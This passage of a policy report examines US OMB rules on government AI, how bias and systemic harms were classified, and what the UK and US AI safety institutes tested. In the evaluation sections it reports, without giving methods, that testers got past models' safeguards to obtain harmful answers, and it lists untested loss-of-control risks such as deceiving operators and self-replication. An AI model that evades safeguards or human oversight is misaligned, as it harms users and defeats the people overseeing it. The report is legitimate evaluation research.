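Young added two lists, one of 14 purposes that agencies had to presume were safety-impacting and one of 14 they had to presume were rights-impacting. Running a dam or a nuclear reactor is on the safety list, while screening tenants, scoring credit and hiring staff are on the rights list. Diagnosing patients and choosing their treatment appear on both, in identical words. Some of the sorting is harder to follow. Police software that detects gunshots is on the rights list, but software that detects weapons or "a violent act" is on the safety list. Forecasting crime is presumed to affect rights, although a forecast for a whole neighbourhood is not obviously about "a specific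 individual or entity". An agency's chief AI officer could rebut a presumption with a documented risk assessment.

Agencies had to follow nine practices for either class, including assessing a system's likely impact, testing it in realistic conditions, having someone outside the development team review it, and monitoring it afterwards. For rights-impacting AI they had to follow six more, including checking whether the system worked significantly worse for some demographic groups, consulting affected communities, telling people about decisions against them, and offering a human review. Where practicable, people could also opt out and have a human handle their case. Agencies had to stop using any system that did not meet the requirements by 1 December 2024, unless they had an extension or a waiver.

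M-24-10 treated discrimination as a matter of rights rather than safety, which led to stricter rules. Those rules did not cover systems that an agency put only in the safety class. "Choosing to summon first responders to an emergency", for example, is only on the safety list. If such a system sent fewer ambulances to mostly Black neighbourhoods, the duty to compare groups would apply only if officials recognised that the system also affected rights. The practices required for both classes gave some protection, because agencies had to examine whether their data were representative and pay special attention to underserved communities.

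Comparing how a program treats different groups is difficult. Suppose an agency uses a program to flag fraudulent benefit claims and tests it on 1,000 claims from each of two ethnic groups. In group A, 200 of the claims are fraudulent, and in group B, 100 are. In each group, the program catches 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims, and 80 per cent of the claims it flags are fraudulent.

| | Group A | Group B |
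|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 100 |
| Claims flagged | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| Honest claims flagged | 40 of 800 (5%) | 20 of 900 (2.2%) |
| Claims judged correctly | 920 (92%) | 960 (96%) |

Young gave precision and accuracy as examples of what an agency might compare. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is the same for both groups. Accuracy, the share of all claims that the program judges correctly, is lower for group A, and an honest claimant in group A is more than twice as likely to face a false accusation. The program's developer can't remove this gap while keeping the other figures equal, because the rate of false accusations depends on how common fraud is:

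false accusation rate = [fraud rate ÷ (1 − fraud rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × share of fraud caught

If a fraud-detection program has equal precision across groups and catches the same share of fraud in each, but fraud rates differ, the share of innocent people it accuses must also differ, unless it makes no false accusations or catches no fraud. Someone has to decide which gap matters most. That is partly a legal and moral judgement, which is a good reason to involve civil rights lawyers as well as engineers. M-24-10 required agencies to mitigate disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, but set no numerical limit or preferred measure.

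M-24-10 covered many programs that the order's reporting thresholds missed. Young specified that having few parameters or little training data did not make a system "too simple" to count, but she excluded software that only follows rules written by people. The memo applied only to AI that agencies used or that others used on their behalf, so it did not cover a private landlord's screening program.

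M-24-10 also excluded AI used as a component of a national security system. According to OMB (2024), several commenters on the draft feared that agencies would use this exception to shield law enforcement and immigration systems. Young kept the exception, reasoning that other policies governed national security systems. Biden later ordered a separate framework for national security work, but an agency could still avoid M-24-10's specific tests by plausibly describing a border-control program as part of a national security system.

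### One class instead of two

On 3 April 2025 Trump's OMB replaced memo M-24-10 with M-25-21. In explaining the change, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated purchasing rules had slowed the government's adoption of AI (White House, 2025).

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, OMB merged the two classes into one, "high-impact AI". This class covers AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on civil rights, access to housing or jobs, health and safety, critical infrastructure and other areas. Agencies had a year to adopt a single set of practices. They still had to test systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, offer appeals where appropriate, and stop using those that did not comply. Small,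 short pilot projects were exempt under certain conditions.

OMB's new memo still treats discrimination as a concern. An agency's impact assessment must describe any data about groups that federal law protects, and how the agency plans to mitigate harms "such as unlawful discrimination". The agency must also monitor for effects that may break civil rights law. But the memo drops M-24-10's explicit instruction to compare a system's performance across demographic groups, along with the duty to notify people of decisions against them and the general option to choose a human instead. M-24-10 also covered "harmful bias" and losses of "equity" that might be lawful, whereas the new memo refers to unlawful discrimination.

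In the benefits program example, an agency might still count false accusations by group, because unlawful discrimination is hard to detect otherwise. It could instead decide that reading complaints was enough.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasises what the two memos have in common. The Federation of American Scientists also finds similarities but describes the newer approach as more flexible and more dependent on the agencies. These descriptions fit the memos' general structure better than their rules on discrimination, where the loss of specific duties is substantial. The new high-impact class remained in use, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still required agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

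Harris had wanted rights and physical safety under one heading. In M-25-21, the Trump administration roughly combined the two for the government's own AI, but left the people she was worried about with fewer specific protections.

### The safety institutes and the scientists

The British government left bias to other bodies at the summit, but later made it one of its institute's testing priorities. In the institute's founding paper, it said that existing harms from AI would probably increase as people used AI more. The institute might also develop ways to analyse training data for bias.

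Under the same paper, the institute was to avoid duplicating others' work and concentrate on research that universities and companies could not or did not do. The government named several organisations whose work on societal impacts it could build on, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. A director who took the rule against duplication seriously could have concluded that others were already covering bias adequately and assigned the institute's staff to biological weapons instead. The government removed bias from the institute's remit in 2025.

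The US institute's strategic vision of May 2024 included risks to individual rights within AI safety, which was closer to Harris's speech than to the layout of Biden's order. Five months later, Biden's Memorandum gave the institute much firmer instructions about weapons than about rights. Staff had a deadline for seeking tests for weapons risks, but they were to test for bias only "as appropriate" and could postpone that work indefinitely without breaking any instruction. Companies could decline either kind of test.

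Bengio's group put bias under "malfunctions", which suits a hiring program that has accidentally picked up its makers' or users' prejudices. But if an employer deliberately uses AI to reject older applicants, the program is doing what the employer wants, so the case would be closer to misuse than to malfunction.

| Document | Where bias appears | What officials had to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Summit guide | A wider societal risk | Leave it to other processes |
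| Bletchley Declaration | Outside the paragraph on frontier safety risks | Cooperate in general terms |
| Executive Order 14110 | Civil rights, red-teaming and hospital safety | Guidance, studies and enforcement of existing law |
| UK founding paper | A societal impact of advanced AI | Test for it |
| M-24-10 | Rights-impacting AI | Compare groups; fix harmful disparities or stop |
| US strategic vision | Risks to individual rights | Nothing specific |
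| Memorandum | Voluntary safety testing | Test "as appropriate" |
| International AI Safety Report | A malfunction | Nothing |
| M-25-21 | High-impact AI | Mitigate unlawful discrimination; method left to agencies |

### Should a safety institute test for bias?

The best argument for giving some of this work to a safety institute is that many companies build products on the same few models. If a model rates a CV lower when it has a woman's name on it, every employer who uses the model to sort applications may discriminate in the same way. An institute with early access could give the model thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and compare the scores. This test costs little and could catch the problem before hundreds of employers had made the same mistake. Civil rights offices usually get involved only after someone has complained.

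But such a test can't show whether a particular employer discriminates. One employer might remove names before giving the CVs to the model. Another might use a model that passed the test but tell it to reject anyone with a two-year gap in employment, which would exclude many mothers. To judge that case, an official needs to know about the job, the applicants and the law, and a safety institute would usually know none of these things.

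Experience with M-24-10 and M-25-21 also suggests that the label matters less than the duties attached to it. A safety institute that could only ask companies for access was a poor substitute for an office that could sue them. It seems sensible for an institute to run the cheap tests on shared models and leave investigations of particular employers and landlords to the civil rights authorities, as long as those authorities get the test results. The UK's founding paper provided for sharing findings with regulators, though a regulator would still have needed staff who could use them.

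## Jobs, market power, privacy and other effects on society

An AI system can harm people even when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. The insurer in the earlier example buys software that handles claims well, and two thousand clerks lose their jobs. A developer can become so dominant that its customers have no other supplier, or build data centres that strain a region's electricity supply. In their texts, governments acknowledged several of these harms but did not tell any safety institute to work on jobs or market power.

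### Harms that governments left to others

In its guide to the Bletchley summit, the UK government called "mass automation" a societal risk and left it to other international and domestic processes. The guide's glossary defines the term as software completing tasks faster, more efficiently and more cheaply than people can, and does not mention job losses. The government said it was considering such risks through its white paper on AI regulation and "wider work across government". But the white paper's five principles were safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the chance to contest a decision, and a company could follow all five while replacing its workers with software.

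In the foreword to the institute's founding paper, Donelan warned about labour markets and concentrated power, but neither appears in the UK government's priorities for the institute's first evaluations. Those priorities include privacy harms and psychological impacts, and the paper mentions chatbots that had encouraged harmful actions. The institute might also look for ways to reduce the "filter bubble" effects of personalised assistants, which can keep showing people what they already agree with.

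One practical reason for the difference is that staff can test whether a model reveals someone's phone number or encourages a distressed user to hurt himself, but they can't test a model to learn whether an insurer will dismiss its clerks, which also depends on wages, customers and the law. However, the paper allowed the institute to collect data on how people use AI and said that its priorities would probably expand, so later work on jobs was possible.

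Biden's executive order has more detailed instructions, all of them outside section 4 on safety:

- **Competition (section 5).** Agencies were to use their powers to promote competition in AI, including by dealing with concentrated control of key inputs. Biden encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers too. He also asked for recommendations on copyright, to follow a study by the Copyright Office.
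- **Workers (section 6).** The Council of Economic Advisers had 180 days to report on AI's effects on the labour market. The Secretary of Labor had the same time to report on how well federal agencies could support displaced workers, and to publish good practices for employers.
- **Consumers (section 8).** Biden encouraged independent regulators to protect consumers from fraud and threats to privacy, and asked the communications regulator to consider acting on AI-assisted robocalls.
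- **Privacy (section 9).** The White House budget office was to identify the personal data that agencies bought from brokers. NIST was to write guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what published results reveal about any one person.

None of these instructions would have stopped the insurer from dismissing its clerks. Biden mostly treated AI as a help to the environment, and asked for a report on how it could improve the electric grid. In the Memorandum, he treated AI's demand for electricity mainly as a problem of supply, and told officials to speed up permits for AI infrastructure and the clean power to run it. The Bletchley Declaration mentions privacy and the digital divide between countries, but not job losses or monopoly.

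### The Report's six systemic risks

By contrast, Bengio's group of scientists devoted nearly 40 pages of the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* to six "systemic risks": labour markets, the gap between countries in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The evidence for these risks varied a great deal.

**Labour markets.** One study the group cited estimated that existing AI could affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones. Those figures cover lawyers who draft contracts faster as well as translators who lose work. Measured losses were much smaller. Four months after its release, ChatGPT had reduced the number of writing jobs on one online platform by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. Among firms that used AI, 27 per cent said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks. Only 5 per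 cent said it had changed how many people they employed, and more than half of those reported an increase.

Whether automation reduces employment depends partly on demand. If software lets each clerk handle twice as many claims, an insurer needs half as many clerks, unless lower prices bring in twice as many customers. Some economists thought widespread automation and falling wages were possible within ten years, while others did not expect such rapid change. Bengio's group attributed the disagreement largely to different expectations about how fast AI would improve and firms would adopt it.

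The evidence on what happens to people who lose their jobs was firmer. Studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report* found that displaced workers earn 5 to 30 per cent less for as long as 20 years, even after finding new work, and that their risk of dying rises by 50 to 100 per cent in the first year. If about six of the insurer's two thousand clerks would normally die in a given year, an increase of that size would mean three to six more deaths. The estimate might not apply to them, because it comes from job losses in general, and a clerk who quickly finds similar work is probably at less risk. But even an engineer who counts only damage to health would have some reason to care about mass dismissals.

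**The research gap.** Developers in the United States produced 56 per cent of the notable general-purpose models of 2023. Bengio's group attributed the gap between countries mainly to the cost of computing. A top AI chip cost $20,000 to $30,000 in November 2024, and a developer might use 10,000 of them to train a leading model, at a total cost of $200 million to $300 million. Researchers in poorer countries often have to adapt foreign models, which tend to be less accurate in languages rare in their training data. The group found no evidence that training programmes would help these countries produce significant models of their own.

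This is the hardest of the six to recognise as a safety risk, since a country's lack of a car industry, for example, would not be considered a road safety problem. But the section also covers "ghost work", the mostly hidden labour of people who label and clean data for AI developers, often in poorer countries. Some have to look at graphic material and develop post-traumatic stress disorder, which is clearly a harm to health.

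**Market concentration.** Three companies controlled 67 per cent of the world's cloud computing. Large AI developers can spread the cost of a model over more customers and use those customers' data to help train the next one. The group said there was a consensus that the market was highly concentrated.

It was much less certain about "single points of failure", where many organisations depend on one model and a fault in it affects them all. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) gave the example of several banks relying on the same model. If it advised them all to sell the same asset at once, the price could collapse even though each bank's decision looked sensible. This scenario was hypothetical, and by January 2025 researchers still had no established way to model how such a failure would spread.

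**The environment.** Data centres and data transmission produced about 1 per cent of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, and AI used 10 to 28 per cent of the energy in data centres. Bengio's group multiplied these figures to estimate AI's share of energy-related emissions at 0.1 to 0.28 per cent. This estimate is rough, partly because the first figure includes data networks as well as the data centres covered by the second.

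AI's current share worried the group less than its growth. Computing power used for training was growing about fourfold a year, while the energy needed for each calculation fell by 26 per cent. Energy use for training was therefore growing by a factor of about

4 × (1 − 0.26) ≈ 3 a year.

Bengio's interim report estimated that the largest training runs of 2023 used about 40 gigawatt-hours. After seven years of threefold growth, one run would take

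40 × 3⁷ ≈ 87,000 gigawatt-hours,

which is more than half of what all American data centres used in 2022. A shortage of money or electricity would probably slow this growth first. The January edition of the *International AI Safety Report* also cites a forecast by the International Energy Agency that data centres would account for less than a tenth of the growth in global electricity demand between 2023 and 2030. The effects could still be large in particular places. In Ireland, data centres already used over 20 per cent of all electricity in 2023.

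**Privacy.** A model can reveal personal information from its training data, leak what users tell it, or help someone find out private facts about a stranger. The last of these is misuse, so not every harm in this category comes from AI working as intended. The Report's key findings list privacy violations among the "well established" harms, but its summary says researchers had found no evidence of widespread violations. Both can be true because researchers had shown that models could leak training data but had not found that they often did so in practice. Finding few violations is weak evidence that they are rare, though, since people often don't know their data has been exposed.

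**Copyright.** Developers train models on books, news articles and pictures that belong to other people. Countries differ on whether this breaks the law, and American courts were still hearing cases such as the *New York Times*' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. About 60 per cent of popular datasets in the most widely used open repositories had wrong or missing licence information, so even a careful developer could have trouble complying.

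Copyright also affects safety research. Bengio's group reported that developers were disclosing less about their training data because they feared lawsuits. Without that information, outside researchers will find it harder to estimate how likely a model is to produce biased or private material.

### Why a safety report could include them

The Report did not commit any office to act, so adding a chapter on copyright took only some of the writers' time, and no institute had to hire a copyright lawyer. The UK government also agreed that the scientists should have complete independence.

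Many governments also influenced the scope. Bengio thanked the expert panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" for the interim edition. Thirty countries had nominated members to the panel, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The involvement of these countries may explain why the research gap is on the list, since it matters more to a country like Kenya than to the UK.

The interim edition's glossary also defined "safety and security" very broadly, as the "protection, wellbeing, and autonomy" of the population, which could cover all six risks. In January 2025, Bengio's group replaced this with a definition about avoiding harmful outputs but kept the same six risks, so the definition probably did not determine which risks were listed.

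*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique based on systems engineering, points out that the January edition does not discuss how complete its lists are or how the contributors chose and negotiated the risks. Because the edition states no test for inclusion, listing a subject shows only that the contributors thought it worth covering.

### From six systemic risks to two

| Systemic risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
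|---|---|---|---|
| Labour markets | Included | Included | Included |
| Gap between countries | "Global AI divide" | "Global AI R&D divide" | No section |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | Included | Included | No section |
| Environment | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Privacy | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Copyright | Included | Included | Dropped |
| Human autonomy | No section | No section | New |

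The first two lists differ only in the name of the research gap. The interim edition also had a section on "cross-cutting risk factors", such as companies' incentives to release products quickly. The January 2025 edition covered much of this under the general challenges of managing risk.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that "extensive consultation" had led them to narrow the 2026 edition to emerging risks at the frontier. They argued that careful analysis is most valuable where evidence is thinnest, and that a narrower scope would complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. They also cited the Bletchley Declaration, which distinguished frontier safety risks from broader concerns such as fairness and privacy.

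The edition also drops the sections on the research gap and market concentration, but the footnote giving examples of what the new scope excludes does not mention them. Some of that material remains under labour markets, where Bengio and colleagues discuss how AI could move income from workers to shareholders and widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw says the edition reviews "concentration of power", but no section is devoted to it.

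The idea of emerging risks does not fully explain which topics were cut and which were kept. Environmental harm and market concentration were cut, but they also arise at the frontier, because training the largest models uses the most electricity and costs too much for most competitors. Labour markets were kept, although they are not among the Declaration's frontier risks. The wish to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work explains the cuts better, but this reason holds only if the panel actually covers those subjects. British officials made a similar argument in 2023 for leaving bias and automation to other bodies, and it had the same weakness.

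Labour market effects fit the new scope because they depend heavily on what future systems can do. Bengio and colleagues reported new evidence that clarified these effects but did not settle the debate. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Others found that employment had fallen since late 2022 among younger workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it had held steady or grown among their older colleagues. An average can hide this harm because gains among experienced workers may offset losses among people looking for their first job.

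The new section on human autonomy covers AI's effects on people's ability to think for themselves and act on their own choices. In one clinical study, after several months of using AI, doctors became about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The section also covers "AI companions", chatbots designed for emotional conversation. Some studies linked frequent use to loneliness, but lonely people may be more likely to use a companion, and Bengio and colleagues called the evidence "early-stage and mixed".

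This is close to the psychological harm that the UK government wanted its institute to test for in 2023. It can also occur when a product works as designed, since a companion that keeps its user talking until three in the morning may be a commercial success.

### Whose job are these harms?

One argument for treating these harms as safety issues is their scale. Bengio's interim report described research on a future in which AI does almost all knowledge work more cheaply than people, which could cause wages to collapse and severe unemployment, but it called such scenarios "relatively fringe" among economists. Governments treat losing control of AI as a safety issue even though its likelihood is also contested, so uncertainty alone is a poor reason to exclude effects on jobs.

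The harms also share a cause in the growth of computing power, which makes models more capable but also raises their energy use and makes it harder for small companies to compete. A government that treats these effects separately may solve one problem by making another worse. For example, if a competition authority helped five new companies enter the market, customers would depend less on any one model. But the companies might test their models less thoroughly as they raced to release them first, and together they would use more electricity. Somebody in government should compare these effects before the authority acts.

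That is a good reason to study the harms together, but a weaker reason to make a safety institute responsible for them. As with bias, other offices have stronger powers. A competition authority can block a takeover, and a data-protection regulator can fine a company. The *International AI Safety Report* noted that regulators were increasingly enforcing privacy law against companies that used AI without proper safeguards. The case for leaving copyright to the courts is even stronger, because the main dispute is over who owns what, and courts regularly settle such disputes.

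Leaving jobs to labour law is less reassuring, because it mostly governs how employers may dismiss people and seldom stops them from replacing workers with software. Governments can pay for benefits and retraining, but Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence that retraining works. A safety institute would have no better remedy, but it could test how well new models do clerical work and warn the labour ministry early. Bengio and colleagues caution that such tests may not predict changes in employment or wages.

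Single points of failure most deserve a safety institute's time. If hundreds of hospitals use the same model and an update makes it misread prescriptions, patients could die in many places on the same day. A competition lawyer would mainly ask whether the developer had overcharged the hospitals or shut out its rivals, and a hospital inspector would see the problem at only one hospital. An institute with access to the model could test the update before the hospitals installed it, but it would also need to know which hospitals used the model and whether they could manage without it for a day.

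## What the two safety institutes tested

By the end of 2024, the UK and US institutes had both tested new models before their public release. They looked mainly for skills that could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for the ability to carry out long tasks without supervision. The three main sets of results they published before 2025 do not cover bias, privacy or jobs.

### Access without authority

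On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met executives from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they agreed to work together on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, against "national security, safety and societal risks". China had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but was not among these ten countries. The leaders wanted tests for both safety and societal risks, but by naming the two separately they used "safety" more narrowly than the UK government did that month in its institute's founding paper.

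The UK institute could examine a model but not stop a company from releasing it. In the founding paper, the UK government said that evaluations were not pass-or-fail tests and attached no conditions for deployment to them. Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* in November 2024 that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model's safety. This was sensible, since nobody knew how to test for every danger and a certified model might still have caused a disaster. But it also meant that a company could learn that its safeguards were weak and release the model anyway.

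The US institute had no more authority than the UK institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it planned to work with the UK institute to give them feedback, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Two months later Biden's Memorandum made it the government's main contact for companies on testing, but companies could still decline testing. In June 2024 the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had set out priorities that gave testing an "initial focus" on capabilities that could threaten national security. NIST published her slides alongside those of its chief AI adviser, Tabassi, in *AI Innovation Lab* (2024).

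### The UK tests of April 2024

The UK institute (AISI) tested five language models that people were already using in April 2024 and published the results in May in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It replaced the models' names with colours, so readers could see what leading models could do but not which company had made each one.

Staff tested hacking skills with "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must find text hidden in a computer system, for example by breaking a weak code. They used 83 challenges meant for high-school students and 12 meant for university students. Experts wrote another ten in private, because solutions to the public ones might have been in a model's training data. Each model had three attempts at each challenge. The best models solved more than half of the school challenges but made little progress on the university ones. They did about as well on the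 private challenges, so they probably had not just memorised the answers.

UK AISI staff wrote over 600 private chemistry and biology questions and compared the models' answers with those of human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. (The institute says models have since far surpassed people with doctorates on its biology questions.) These tests focused on retrieving knowledge, as UK AISI acknowledged, and a person who knows how to grow a pathogen can still fail in the laboratory. The institute was already running its human uplift studies as randomised trials.

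The institute also gave models software tools and tasks to complete alone, and sorted the tasks by how long an expert engineer would need. Two models completed 20 to 40 per cent of the tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, such as fixing a fault on a computer. They completed none of the longer tasks, some of which would take up to 20 hours. This was mildly reassuring about loss of control, since a system that could not finish a day's work alone would probably have struggled to escape human oversight.

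The results on safeguards were the worst. Using a prepared template or a few steps that a program could automate, staff got every model they tested to answer almost every harmful question at least once in five tries. One model answered up to 28 per cent of the institute's private set of harmful questions without any attack. The same attacks caused little loss of accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects, so an attacker who got past the safeguards could expect a useful answer.

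### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two institutes next jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave their findings to each company before release. Two to four weeks after release, they published summaries in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

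Both exercises covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The institutes included AI development partly because a model that is bad at hacking might still help someone build one that is good at it. They also tested Claude's safeguards.

Staff ran the same tests on each new model and on models already on the market, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. If a new model is no better at hacking than one that anyone can already use, releasing it probably adds little danger. But many small improvements could still add up to a large one, even if each model performs much like the last.

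| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" cyber tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (best human result = 100%) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

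The US institute took its 40 cyber challenges from Cybench, which Stanford researchers had compiled from professional-level competitions. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. By that measure, o1 solved 18 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The gap was narrower on single attempts, where o1's average success rate was 34.5 per cent and the comparison model's was 29.8 per cent. No model solved a challenge that had taken the first successful human team more than 75 minutes.

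With so few tasks, the choice of tasks has a large effect on the score. The institutes expressed this uncertainty as a standard error, which for tasks that a model either solves or fails is

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ (N − 1)],

where p is the share solved and N is the number of tasks. For o1 on the American challenges, this gives √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 39), or about 8 percentage points. UK staff had only 13 tasks at the "apprentice" level, which they defined as the skill of someone with one to three years' professional experience. The same formula gives an error of about 14 points there, so o1's ten-point deficit is weak evidence that it was the poorer hacker.

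The institutes tested the same version of the upgraded Claude in both exercises, but its scores changed. In the UK tests, it solved 36 per cent of apprentice tasks in the first exercise and 46 per cent in the second. On the US machine-learning tasks, it scored 57 per cent in the first exercise, but no comparison model, including Claude, scored above 49 per cent in the second. The changes must have come from chance or from the testing, such as the software around the model or the way staff scored repeated attempts. The o1 scores have a further problem, because the version the institutes received had trouble using software tools and staff had to work around the faults.

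The US institute tested the models on biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research, including how to correct a laboratory procedure. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that without extra tools Claude did significantly worse than human experts on every subject except reading tables. With software for analysing DNA, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. In the later exercise, staff removed the multiple-choice options from some of these questions, and o1 usually did worse. Some of its wrong answers were very close, such as 380 instead of 379. The US institute was unsure what o1's results meant for real-world risk. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings for either model.

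Both institutes got past Claude's safeguards in most cases, often with publicly known methods. Anthropic had the findings before it released the model. The institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that developers could protect against misuse in other ways. They published no safeguard tests for o1, perhaps because the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public one.

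In both technical reports, the institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release". The warning was fair, because they had tested a few abilities for a short time, and the danger also depends on who uses a model and what obstacles they face.

### Harms missing from the published tests

The table compares the first priorities listed in the UK institute's founding paper with the results from April 2024 and the two joint exercises.

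| Priority in 2023 | Published results | No published results in these exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry | Ability to persuade, run disinformation campaigns or acquire weapons |
| Societal impacts | None | Bias, privacy, psychological harm, effects on democracy |
| System safety and security | Attempts to get past safeguards | Security of model weights |
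| Loss of control | Working alone; developing AI | Deceiving operators, self-replication, adapting to intervention |

Even the cyber tests had large gaps. UK staff listed nine relevant skills, but in the o1 exercise they did not test social engineering (tricking people into giving access) or knowledge of critical infrastructure. Their difficulty scale went up to the skills of a well-resourced nation state, but only two tasks were at expert level and none were above it. Officials can therefore learn more from the results about what a beginner could do with o1 than about what a hostile intelligence service could.

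The institutes also did work that they did not publish. Ilott and Leung reported that the UK institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year, but could not release all the results because they often contained sensitive material. They listed effects on society among the subjects of its tests. An earlier paper by the UK AI Safety Institute had summarised two case studies, one of them on bias, so the institute did not ignore the subject. But secrecy is a poor explanation for the lack of bias results in the main exercises, because publishing how often a model prefers male job applicants would not create a security risk.

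Some published testing had little to do with risk. In October and November 2024, the two institutes and their counterpart in Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on standard benchmarks, including one in fourteen languages. NIST said the purpose was to learn how to run tests jointly, and the testers accepted that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

### Staff and money for the wider harms

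In February 2024 the UK institute's chair announced that the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield would lead its work on societal impacts (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). The institute then had 23 technical researchers and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. In September it published a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like, which is relevant to the psychological harms in the founding paper. Its large studies of persuasion and of voters' use of chatbots came out in late 2025, long after the joint tests.

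The institute also paid outside researchers to study "systemic AI safety", a term that UK AISI's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* explains much as Bengio's group explained systemic risks. The fund totalled £8.5 million. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase opened in October 2024 with £4 million, enough for about 20 grants of up to £200,000. That first phase was equal to 4 per cent of the £100 million that the government initially put into the Taskforce, though the comparison is only a rough guide to priorities because the Taskforce had other jobs besides safety research.

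Over 300 teams applied. The 20 winning projects, listed in UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, include research on disinformation during security incidents, models that can work out where a photograph was taken, and how automation affects workers' skills. Discrimination is not among the seven themes the institute used to describe the projects, though some of the researchers may have studied it. The fund supported research on several harms that the model tests had missed, but mostly through small, short projects at universities. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary when applications opened, described his focus as "speeding up the adoption of AI" and presented the grants as a way to earn the public's trust.

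In the United States, parts of NIST outside the safety institute did most of the work on wider harms. Tabassi's timeline includes Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme NIST announced in May 2024 to study how AI systems affect people in realistic use, and a planned guide to inclusive hiring. Neither is in Kelly's plan for the institute. The institute's draft guidance from July 2024, AI 800-1, advised developers of dual-use foundation models on the risk of misuse. A hiring program that ranks women lower by accident is not being misused, so its developer would have needed to look to NIST's other work for help.

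### Why hacking and biology came first

The institutes tested some harms more than others partly because some are easier to measure on a single model. A computer can mark a capture-the-flag challenge because the right answer is always the same piece of text. Nobody has a similar answer key for trust in elections, and the UK government expected some of AI's effects on society to be "diffuse and hard-to-measure". The gaps in the cyber tests support this explanation. Although hacking was a high priority, UK staff left out social engineering, saying that automated tests are of limited use for it.

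But some wider harms are easy to test for, as the earlier example of paired CVs shows. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), a study of governments' use of evaluations, includes social impact among the things evaluators try to understand. The UK institute was also willing to run slow, expensive trials with human participants when the subject was chemistry or biology. With funding, the same method could measure AI's influence on people, which the institute's staff later studied with nearly 100,000 participants, according to Gausen in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*.

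The joint exercises took place in the short time before a release, which could also help explain what they left out. Officials can't study how millions of people use a model before its release, and according to the founding paper, some work on societal impacts would wait for usage data. But the models tested in April 2024 were already in public use, so this doesn't explain what those tests left out.

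Some evidence also supports the UK government's argument that weapons tests need secret knowledge. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US institute with its cyber tests of o1, and staff from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. But the institute ran its main published tests on public questions and challenges that any university could have used. It also had early access to the models, which universities usually lacked, but that access would have been just as useful in a test for bias. The need for secret knowledge therefore doesn't explain why an institute would leave out the other harms.

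The strongest evidence suggests that the institutes chose their priorities deliberately. Ilott and Leung wrote that the UK institute focused on "the gravest of risks", which they saw as a special responsibility of governments. They also reported that 28 international partners at the Seoul summit had singled out chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. Kelly's slides show that the US institute had chosen national security as its starting point four months before Biden signed the Memorandum. Companies may have influenced the choice too, though this is only a guess. They could refuse access, and a developer might prefer a test for biological weapons to one that could help a rejected job applicant sue.

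Party politics seems to have had little effect on what the British institute tested before 2025. Conservative ministers founded the institute and were in office when it ran its April 2024 tests. Labour won the general election that July, and in the autumn the institute tested Claude and o1 for much the same abilities as in April.

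## How the UK and US changed their institutes' remits in 2025

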